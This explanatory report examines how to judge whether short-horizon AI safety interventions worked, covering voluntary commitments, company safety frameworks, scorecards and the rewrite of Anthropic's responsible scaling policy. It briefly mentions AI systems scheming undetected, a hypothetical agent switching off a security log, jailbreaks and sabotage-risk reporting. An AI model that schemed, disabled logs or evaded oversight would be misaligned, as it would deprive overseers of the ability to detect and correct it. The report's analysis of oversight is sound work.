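# Measuring whether short-horizon AI safety interventions worked

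## What are short-horizon AI safety interventions, and what does "worked" mean?

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. The harm might come from people who use AI models to design weapons or break into computer systems, or from AI systems that act against the intentions of the people running them. An intervention is a project to reduce such risk, such as a campaign, a law, a testing programme or a technical safeguard. It is short-horizon if its backers expect its main effect within about two years. Examples include lobbying for a bill in the current legislative session and building a monitor that a company could switch on next spring. Teaching undergraduates who might run a government laboratory in 2040 does not qualify, because the main effect would come much later.

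MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report*, the lead author's page on the project, describes how a small team asked 48 experts in 2025 which AI safety projects would make the biggest difference within two years if money and talent were no limit. The experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU's AI Office, several government AI safety institutes and research organisations such as METR and RAND. The interviews produced 208 proposals in eight domains, including technical alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), international coordination and crisis preparation. Senior participants at a Halcyon Futures retreat looked for weaknesses in the proposals and prioritised them. The team also shared the report with the OpenAI Foundation, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and other funders to help them plan.

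The experts were asked for projects that would make them "feel substantially better" about humanity's course, and MxSchons mentions no other criterion for success. That is a sensible way to get ideas from busy people, but it would not much help one of those funders decide in 2027 whether a project from the list had succeeded. An expert may feel better because the project worked, or because of unrelated good news that month. The experts were also imagining each project with all the money and talent it could use, whereas a funder has to judge the project as it was carried out, perhaps by three people on a one-year grant.

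### Why two years?

The horizon was short because the heads of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) had begun to predict publicly that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. MxSchons found no thorough list of measures that might work in that time, so it set out to make one.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* in January 2025. He thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company, and he wanted a plan that would work for a developer willing to accept a delay of at most three months. The dates were his median forecast, but he argued that anyone who gave them even a 10 percent chance should want a plan too. He also argued that, with two or three years left, planners should assume no scientific breakthroughs or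 big treaties and should work with better versions of the tools they already have.

A year later the tone was more urgent. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage recalled saying in late 2024 that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. That deadline passed without it, and by early 2026 he was arguing for triage, hoping at best to remove 80 percent of the risk with a fifth of the effort that a slower world would have allowed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter to the US government. According to a summary by IFP, a Washington think tank, they claimed, among other things, that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and development. Funders have also sped up. Astralis Foundation's autumn 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million, promised final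 decisions within eight weeks and included a passage headed "The window is closing".

Most people in the field do not seem to expect the decisive moment within two years. The *Survey of AI safety leaders* of February 2026 collected answers from 59 people who were due to attend a meeting on existential risk. It defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave an even chance of AGI by 2033, and only 22 percent gave an even chance by 2030 or earlier. Readers commented that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to work on AI safety or attend such a meeting. If so, a broader sample would probably have given later dates.

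So the case for hurrying has to rest on something other than the typical forecast, such as the smaller chance that AGI comes early. The same survey's median date for a one-in-four chance of AGI was 2030, and people insure against much smaller chances than that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), which grew out of a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025, argues more modestly that forecasts vary widely but have shortened, which strengthens the case for planning early. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, a 2026 list of 11 priorities, also favors acting well before the danger arrives, and wants alignment research to speed up before AI progress does because the AI systems in use at that point will help to build the next ones.

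Two years is a guess about how long people will still have influence, and the harm itself may come later. For example, a project could finish making a company's models harder to steal by 2027, but the theft it prevented might have happened in 2031. The evidence available at the two-year mark will therefore mostly concern the early steps between the funding and the benefit.

### From money to lower risk

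People who evaluate foreign aid call those steps the results chain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the standard definitions in 2002, and its current *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* offers them for use in any field of public policy. The chain runs from inputs (money, staff) through activities to outputs, the goods and services that a project delivers. Outputs should lead to outcomes, which are short- and medium-term effects, and eventually to impact, the lasting change the project was meant to achieve. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide from a British charity that trains aid organisations, warns that agencies use these words inconsistently. Describing each step is therefore safer than relying on its label.

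One example of a short-horizon intervention is a campaign for a law that would require frontier developers to report serious incidents to a government agency. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. A developer might find, for instance, that its software agent has been switching off a security log. It files a report, the agency warns the other developers, and they close the same gap before a more dangerous agent finds it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Incident reports, grouped with the sharing of security information, were among the three that stood out, and more than 60 percent of the experts agreed that they would be effective in each of the four risk areas covered. The survey measured what experts expect, and the results chain lays out what would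 have to happen for reporting to be effective.

| Step | In the campaign | What an observer can check | Visible within two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and activities | Staff and money, meetings with legislators | Accounts, diaries | Yes |
| Output | A draft bill | The text | Yes |
| Outcome | The legislature passes the law | The statute | Sometimes |
| Outcome | Developers file reports | Number, promptness and detail of reports | Only if the law passes early |
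| Outcome | Developers act on the reports | New safeguards, repaired faults | In part, and only with access to the companies |
| Impact | Fewer serious incidents | Incidents over several years | Hardly ever |

Even a successful campaign for a new law leaves little time to measure its effects within two years. If drafting takes six months, passage takes nine, and the legal duty begins six months later, the first reports arrive after month 21, which leaves three months of data. Many campaigns never get that far. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the materials for a dangerous virus by mail. Advocates have urged this for years, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but no law required it when the post appeared.

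A campaign can achieve its visible steps and still be uncertain to reach its goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the law has a 30 percent chance of passing at the start. If it passes, there is a 60 percent chance that developers file informative reports. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that they act on what they learn, and if they act, a 50 percent chance that serious incidents become rarer. The campaign's initial chance of reaching its goal is the product of these four, or 4.5 percent. Passing the law raises it to 15 percent, which is a big improvement but still leaves failure much more likely than success. Even after a funder has seen developers act on the reports, the chance is only 50 percent.

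An indicator is anything observable that evaluators record as a sign of success or failure. The number of reports filed on time is a decent indicator of whether developers obey the law. When people cite the same number as evidence that AI has become safer, they are using it as a proxy, which is an indicator that stands in for an outcome nobody can yet observe. It is a poor proxy for safety because reports may rise when incidents become more common, when companies become more honest, or when more people use the models. There is also no count from before the law to compare it with.

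### Three meanings of "worked"

When people say that a project worked, they may mean that it delivered what it promised, changed what someone did, or lowered risk. The incident-reporting campaign delivers when it produces a competent bill. It changes behaviour when legislators pass the bill and developers comply. It lowers risk if serious incidents become less likely or less harmful than they would otherwise have been.

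Organisations tend to report on delivery and changed behaviour. In its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, Convergence Analysis, a research group of nine people, reported on delivery by counting 20 published articles, a conference on the economic effects of AI and more than 184,000 viewers on social platforms. The group also wrote that its advice had "directly informed" a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on reporting requirements for dual-use AI, meaning AI with both civilian and military uses, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had taken up specific recommendations. These are claims about changed behaviour, but a proposed rule is not binding, and both claims are the group's own account of its influence. Many people advise officials on texts like these, and some of them may have made the same suggestions.

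An intervention's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a reporting law had a 60 percent chance of passing without a campaign, and the campaign raised it to 80 percent. If the law passes, the campaigners can take credit for adding 20 percentage points to its chance of passing, but not for the whole law. Working out how much of a change an intervention caused is called attribution. There are several methods for doing this, but none is easy when the event happens only once.

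Results become harder to attribute to an intervention further along the results chain. ECG's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, guidance for evaluators at the development banks, explains why. Close to the outputs, the counterfactual is nearly the same as the situation before the project began, so comparing before with after is good enough. If nobody had drafted a bill until the campaign did, the campaign can take credit for the draft. Further along, more outside forces affect the result. The law may pass because of a frightening news story, or a developer may tighten its safeguards because a large customer insisted. By the time evaluators count serious incidents, the models have changed, along with the number of people using them and what they use them for. A before-and-after comparison could then show incidents rising even if the law prevented many others.

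Delivery and changed behaviour are necessary for an intervention to work, but they are not enough. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a review of 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, observes that research reduces risk only when governments and AI companies adopt its recommendations. But the recommendation may be wrong, or a company may adopt only the easy parts. A reporting law could even do harm if managers responded by discouraging staff from writing incidents down. Todd says of his own 11 priorities that any intervention could easily make things worse, and he gives no test for finding out which ones did.

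Lower risk is the only one of the three that people want for its own sake. A funder would not think money well spent on a law that was perfectly drafted and fully obeyed but did not reduce the danger. But risk is a probability, which nobody can observe directly. Two years without an AI catastrophe would be likely whether the yearly chance of one was 2 percent or 1 percent. Even a real fall in serious incidents is partly a proxy for lower catastrophic risk, because the smaller accidents that people can count may have different causes from a catastrophe.

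Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* shows how far a carefully stated goal can help. It names two things that the world must achieve at a minimum. By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the files that make up the model must be secure to a stated level on a published scale. And the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming, or secretly working towards goals of its own. Both conditions are more direct measures of lower risk than a count of articles or laws. A team of skilled attackers could test the security condition and get a fairly clear answer. The scheming condition is much harder to test, because an AI that schemed successfully would look to the people checking like one that did not scheme.

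## Does adoption of a safety practice by AI companies count as success?

Few funders can hire skilled attackers to test a frontier developer's security, so they tend to look at what the company has agreed to do, such as whether it has promised to guard its models against theft or published a policy on the subject. Either is a change in behaviour. But "adopted" can mean that a company has only announced a practice, which is a very small success, or that it has written the practice down in enough detail for someone to detect violations, carried it out, or kept to it when doing so takes extra time or money.

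Model weight security is a good example. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Degree of adoption | Example | Evidence needed | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The company signs a pledge to protect its weights | The pledge | Anyone |
| Written down | A policy names the controls and says when they apply | The policy and its earlier versions | Anyone, if the company publishes them |
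| Carried out | Nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval | Access records, trial break-ins | Staff, and any auditor or agency they let in |
| Kept when costly | The company delays a release because the controls are not ready | A record of the decision and its price | Mostly insiders |

Companies do not always go through these stages in order. A company with excellent security may publish nothing about it, which is the main difficulty in scoring companies from outside.

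### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), protect the model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated images and audio. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

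Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to determine whether 16 companies had kept their commitments, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the team split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. Two of the four authors separately scored each company on every indicator and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and all four authors discussed the rest until they reached a decision.

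Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 52 percent in their published abstract (53 percent in another version of the paper). OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the mean was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

One of the three indicators behind that 17 percent is "Insider threat detection program". The signatories had promised a robust programme for catching employees who might steal or leak the weights, and a company scored a point if it showed that it ran one for its own models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to stated levels of model capability, indicated that it had such a programme. Meta, which had said that it intended to set one up, got no point. Nvidia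 and Salesforce sell insider-threat detection to customers, but they also scored zero because neither had clearly said that it protected its own AI systems this way. OpenAI scored zero for lack of evidence. The source listed beside its score is an article headed "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which suggests that the company was doing something, but the scoring rules excluded press reports.

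A company that discloses nothing about a commitment therefore scores zero on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be keeping its promise without saying so, that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and that a company might have good security reasons for keeping quiet. They defend the rule because the promises were public and each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The rule also spares the scorers from guessing. But a funder can conclude from a zero only that the company has not shown that it follows the practice, not that the practice is absent.

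Some companies also received points for commitments that did not apply to them. Watermarking had the highest average score, 92 percent, partly because companies whose models produce no images or audio passed automatically. Among the eight companies whose models do, the average was still 84 percent. Palantir does not develop frontier models, so the detailed tables give it full marks for protecting model weights. This raises the mean score for weight security from 17 to 23 percent and reduces the number of companies at zero from 11 to ten. The abstract's figures are those with Palantir at zero.

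Even a deserved point may not mean much. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a scorecard called AI Lab Watch and thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, they had promised to reward people who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered such rewards, but not for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bug bounties, citing the company's own 2023 announcement. Two careful readers could disagree about the same scheme because the promise was too vague.

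A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for those that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the extra time under the pledge probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies chose to sign first. The researchers recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they did, especially anything they would not have done without the pledge.

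### Twelve safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, policies on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do about them. The simplest measure of adoption is the number of companies that have published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted 12 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), including 10 of the original 16 signatories. Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had signed but not published. IBM and Samsung also signed but appear in neither group. Ten out of 16 is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty attached, and a campaigner who had pushed for the commitments could fairly report it as a success.

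The count gives all twelve documents equal weight, although they differ in quality. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored each one against 65 weighted criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. The score on each criterion runs from 0 percent, for a subject the document never mentions, to 100 percent, for exemplary treatment. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

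Those scores are very low, but Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, since older industries had decades to develop these practices. Anthropic's score of 34 percent also does not mean that it has dealt with a third of the risk. The comparison between companies is probably more useful. A framework that combined the best treatment of each criterion from the twelve companies would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore in practices that at least one competitor has already written into its framework.

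Their most important finding for anyone checking on a promise is that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most consequential steps, including a pause in development. If a policy says that the company may consider pausing when a model passes a danger threshold, managers could comply by briefly discussing a pause and deciding against it. An outsider could not catch a violation, because almost nothing would count as one. All twelve companies also scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague language.

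Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their scores. They read only the companies' frameworks, so a company with strong practices can score badly if its document is thin, and a good document can score well even if the company follows it poorly. They checked whether a framework describes a process but could not tell whether the process was any good. They also acknowledge that reasonable people might score the same passage differently, and that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

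A company's ranking depends on what the scorecard assesses. Meta beat Google DeepMind 21 percent to 20 in SaferAI's assessment because its framework had firmer commitments on some points. AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and testing, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. A funder asking whether Meta had adopted good safety practices could get either answer, depending on which scorecard they used.

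### When keeping a promise costs something

Most of the public evidence about commitments that are burdensome to keep comes from companies that dropped them or did not fully keep them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The final framework, published that August, no longer had them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. But an evaluator who counted xAI's adoption of thresholds as a success in the spring would have had to reverse that judgment by the autumn.

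The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A pledge to pause doesn't constrain a company until a model gets near the threshold, so keeping it in the early years is little evidence that the company will honour it later. A two-year evaluation could easily end before any model gets that close.

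Companies sometimes rush a safety practice they promised to follow, and rushed testing still counts on a checklist as testing before release. Transformer repeated a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into one week. A whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is better evidence of commitment than any policy document, because outsiders could see what the company gave up. The refusal doesn't show whether Anthropic can enforce its limits. When journalists later asked its chief executive about the model's possible role in a military strike that reportedly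 killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

### Have the scorecards changed what companies do?

A scorecard is itself a short-horizon intervention. Its makers hope companies will behave better to avoid a bad mark. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create reputational pressure.

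The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute gathered public evidence up to early June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic also got the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat on pausing had undermined all such frameworks. This single grade covers both how detailed a framework is and whether the company stuck to it.

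The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are true. It often cannot tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little, and it does not try to grade spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. The grades also depend on who the judges are, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates worried about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights openly and leave customers to add their own controls.

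AI Lab Watch began more modestly, as the unfunded work of one person (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*). When Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the site, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked why it had so many numbers, and he replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked what a score of 37 percent meant, which is a fair question for any of these projects.

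The evidence that scorecards change conduct is thin. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that taking part "shows that they care". He may well hear about such discussions, but he also runs the index. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, reported that five of eight companies had answered the survey. In July 2026, five of nine had answered, and xAI had failed to respond for the first time since the index began. Answering a survey also doesn't in itself make a model safer.

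Whistleblowing is a better case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) advised Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI's. A year later, the institute listed Anthropic and OpenAI as the only two of the nine companies that had published one. If the index had influenced Anthropic, we would expect to see a specific request followed by the requested change, as happened here. But Anthropic may already have been preparing the policy, or may have acted because of its own staff, OpenAI's example or new laws. Nobody seems to have published the internal record that would show why it acted.

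Changes in the grades are weaker evidence. Meta published a more detailed framework and rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, but it rose partly because xAI fell. The institute also added a company, a judge and two indicators between those editions.

Research on older scorecards is mildly encouraging. Stelling and colleagues cite studies in which companies often responded to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affected hiring or relations with regulators. Wang and colleagues describe a study of an index that has rated technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. The study, based on internal documents and interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. This finding shows that a scorecard can be useful, but not that companies change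 course because of their scores.

The AI scorecards, too, are only one possible explanation for the changes companies made. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute itself notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. During the same period, while the index was tracking them, four of those five weakened their promises to pause. They might have weakened them further without the index, but no scorecard has yet produced evidence of that.

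## What did responsible scaling policies change?

Anthropic's retreat from pausing is the best documented of these reversals. The company published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023 and replaced it with a very different version on 24 February 2026. That day Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long retrospective on what the old policy had achieved and where it had gone wrong. It is probably the fullest account anyone has given of their own AI safety intervention after more than two years.

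The old policy was a set of if-then commitments. If tests showed a model had a certain dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of the new version that it had grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It had defined ASL-2 (for the models of the time) and ASL-3 (the next step up) in some detail, but had left ASL-4 and beyond mostly blank and planned to fill them in as it learned more.

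Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, but the policy had an escape clause that was later broadened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, of October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

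### Three goals and their results

Karnofsky has reasons both to think well of the original idea and to find fault with the version he replaced. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. A month later he began arguing for the rewrite. His specific claims about what happened inside the company are more useful than his overall verdicts, partly because colleagues could contradict them.

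Karnofsky lists three original goals for responsible scaling policies: getting developers to work urgently on safeguards, trying out practices that governments might later require, and building agreement about the risks. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and METR's first description of these policies did suggest an escape clause. But Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's earlier description of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anyone who took that commitment as the goal would mark the policy down for something Karnofsky's list leaves out. He also wrote the list in 2026, when he already knew the results.

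Karnofsky's clearest example of success is resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, but he puts more weight on its role in coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked innocent requests and decide which customers to exempt, and partner companies that offered the models had to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and a published goal backed by a senior official gave them a reason to cooperate.

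That is decent evidence of influence because it identifies who acted differently and why, but it is one insider's view of what would have happened without the policy. Anthropic notes that some other companies have built similar classifiers, which could mean that the policy influenced them too or that Anthropic would have built its own anyway. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the result justified the effort, and he does not count this kind of misuse among the gravest dangers.

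Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the safeguard's classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's second report on the risks of its models. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, but still rated it no higher than low. If the gap opened after the company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it was still open when Karnofsky wrote his retrospective.

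Karnofsky calls the effect on information security mixed. Anthropic's policy set off a company-wide push, and the company built up its capacity for security work. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it slow to copy something as large as a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew people away from duller work that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

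Staff also disagreed about what they were aiming for. Some thought ASL-3 meant that even skilled employees with authorised access could not steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the limits on data. According to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended a footnote on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. An evaluator judging whether Anthropic had met its security standard would have needed to check which version applied at the time.

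Karnofsky sees real but limited progress on the second goal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring frontier developers to write and publish safety frameworks. No government has come close to requiring the more ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. He concludes that officials are much more willing to require practices companies already follow than ones no company has adopted.

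On the same day, Karnofsky and Anthropic published different verdicts on the third goal, building agreement about the risks. Karnofsky reports "some success", while Anthropic says that using thresholds to create consensus mostly did not work out. Karnofsky is referring to the company's published risk assessments, which he says also changed habits inside it. When somebody proposes weakening a safeguard, colleagues now point out that they will have to explain the change in the next report. Anthropic was judging a more ambitious plan, in which it would use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act too.

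Over a wide range of model capabilities, the evidence was too weak to make a strong case that the risk was either low or high, though the policy's designers had expected everyone to see when a model crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

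### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Karnofsky's most serious criticism concerns the levels above ASL-3. Staff generally understood that the next thresholds would require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope the models didn't reach the thresholds.

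The policy also affected how Anthropic assessed its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a company would publish much the same statement whether its model really fell short of the threshold or it had talked itself out of declaring the threshold crossed.

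Anthropic made one such statement on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised. The rewrite on 24 February removed the threshold.

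### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several former commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, subject to the escape clause | No general pledge. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if it had to catch up with competitors that all had strong safeguards |
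| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the industry |
| AI that can replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No threshold. The next one is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress |
| ASL-3 safeguards against weapons misuse | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Occasional reports, such as one on safeguards in May 2025 | A Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

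Anthropic's main argument for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic paused and the others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME, in a remark repeated by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cites a RAND report on securing model weights, which found that its highest security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

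This argument depends on how others would respond to a pause. Karnofsky expects that some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would only look alarmist while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous. Williams and Freund think a pause could have credibly signaled that the company took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to solve the collective action problem. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, so neither prediction was tested. Williams and Freund also point out that if collective action is the obstacle, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

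The problem was known before 2026. The policy's designers included the escape clause because they had foreseen that competitors might not follow, and Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by the time of the rewrite. The difference in 2026 was that the thresholds with demanding requirements were getting close.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made it less burdensome for the company to admit that a model had crossed a capability threshold. If a model meets the new threshold for accelerating AI research and Anthropic has heavily redacted its Risk Report, the company must obtain an outside review, which is far less disruptive than a pause. In theory, this should make the reports more candid, but the evidence so far is mixed. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first Risk Report on automated research, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes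 to the public version.

The second report, in August 2026, placed Anthropic just below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public version disclosed some of this doubt, since SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed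 the early warning threshold.

METR could say this only because Anthropic had shown it the private version. That access is a real but limited gain in openness. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

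### Did the promises ever bind?

Critics see the rewrite as proof that the early enthusiasm for these policies rested on nonbinding promises. Supporters counted each published framework as progress, and much of the value they saw was in what the company promised to do later, when its models became dangerous. Anthropic could change those promises whenever its board agreed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new document as a plan of action that depends on trusting the company. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic will not meet the standards it recommends for everyone, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

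In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first ASL-3 model without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered the tests that would warn of them. The company disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, where few people were likely to look.

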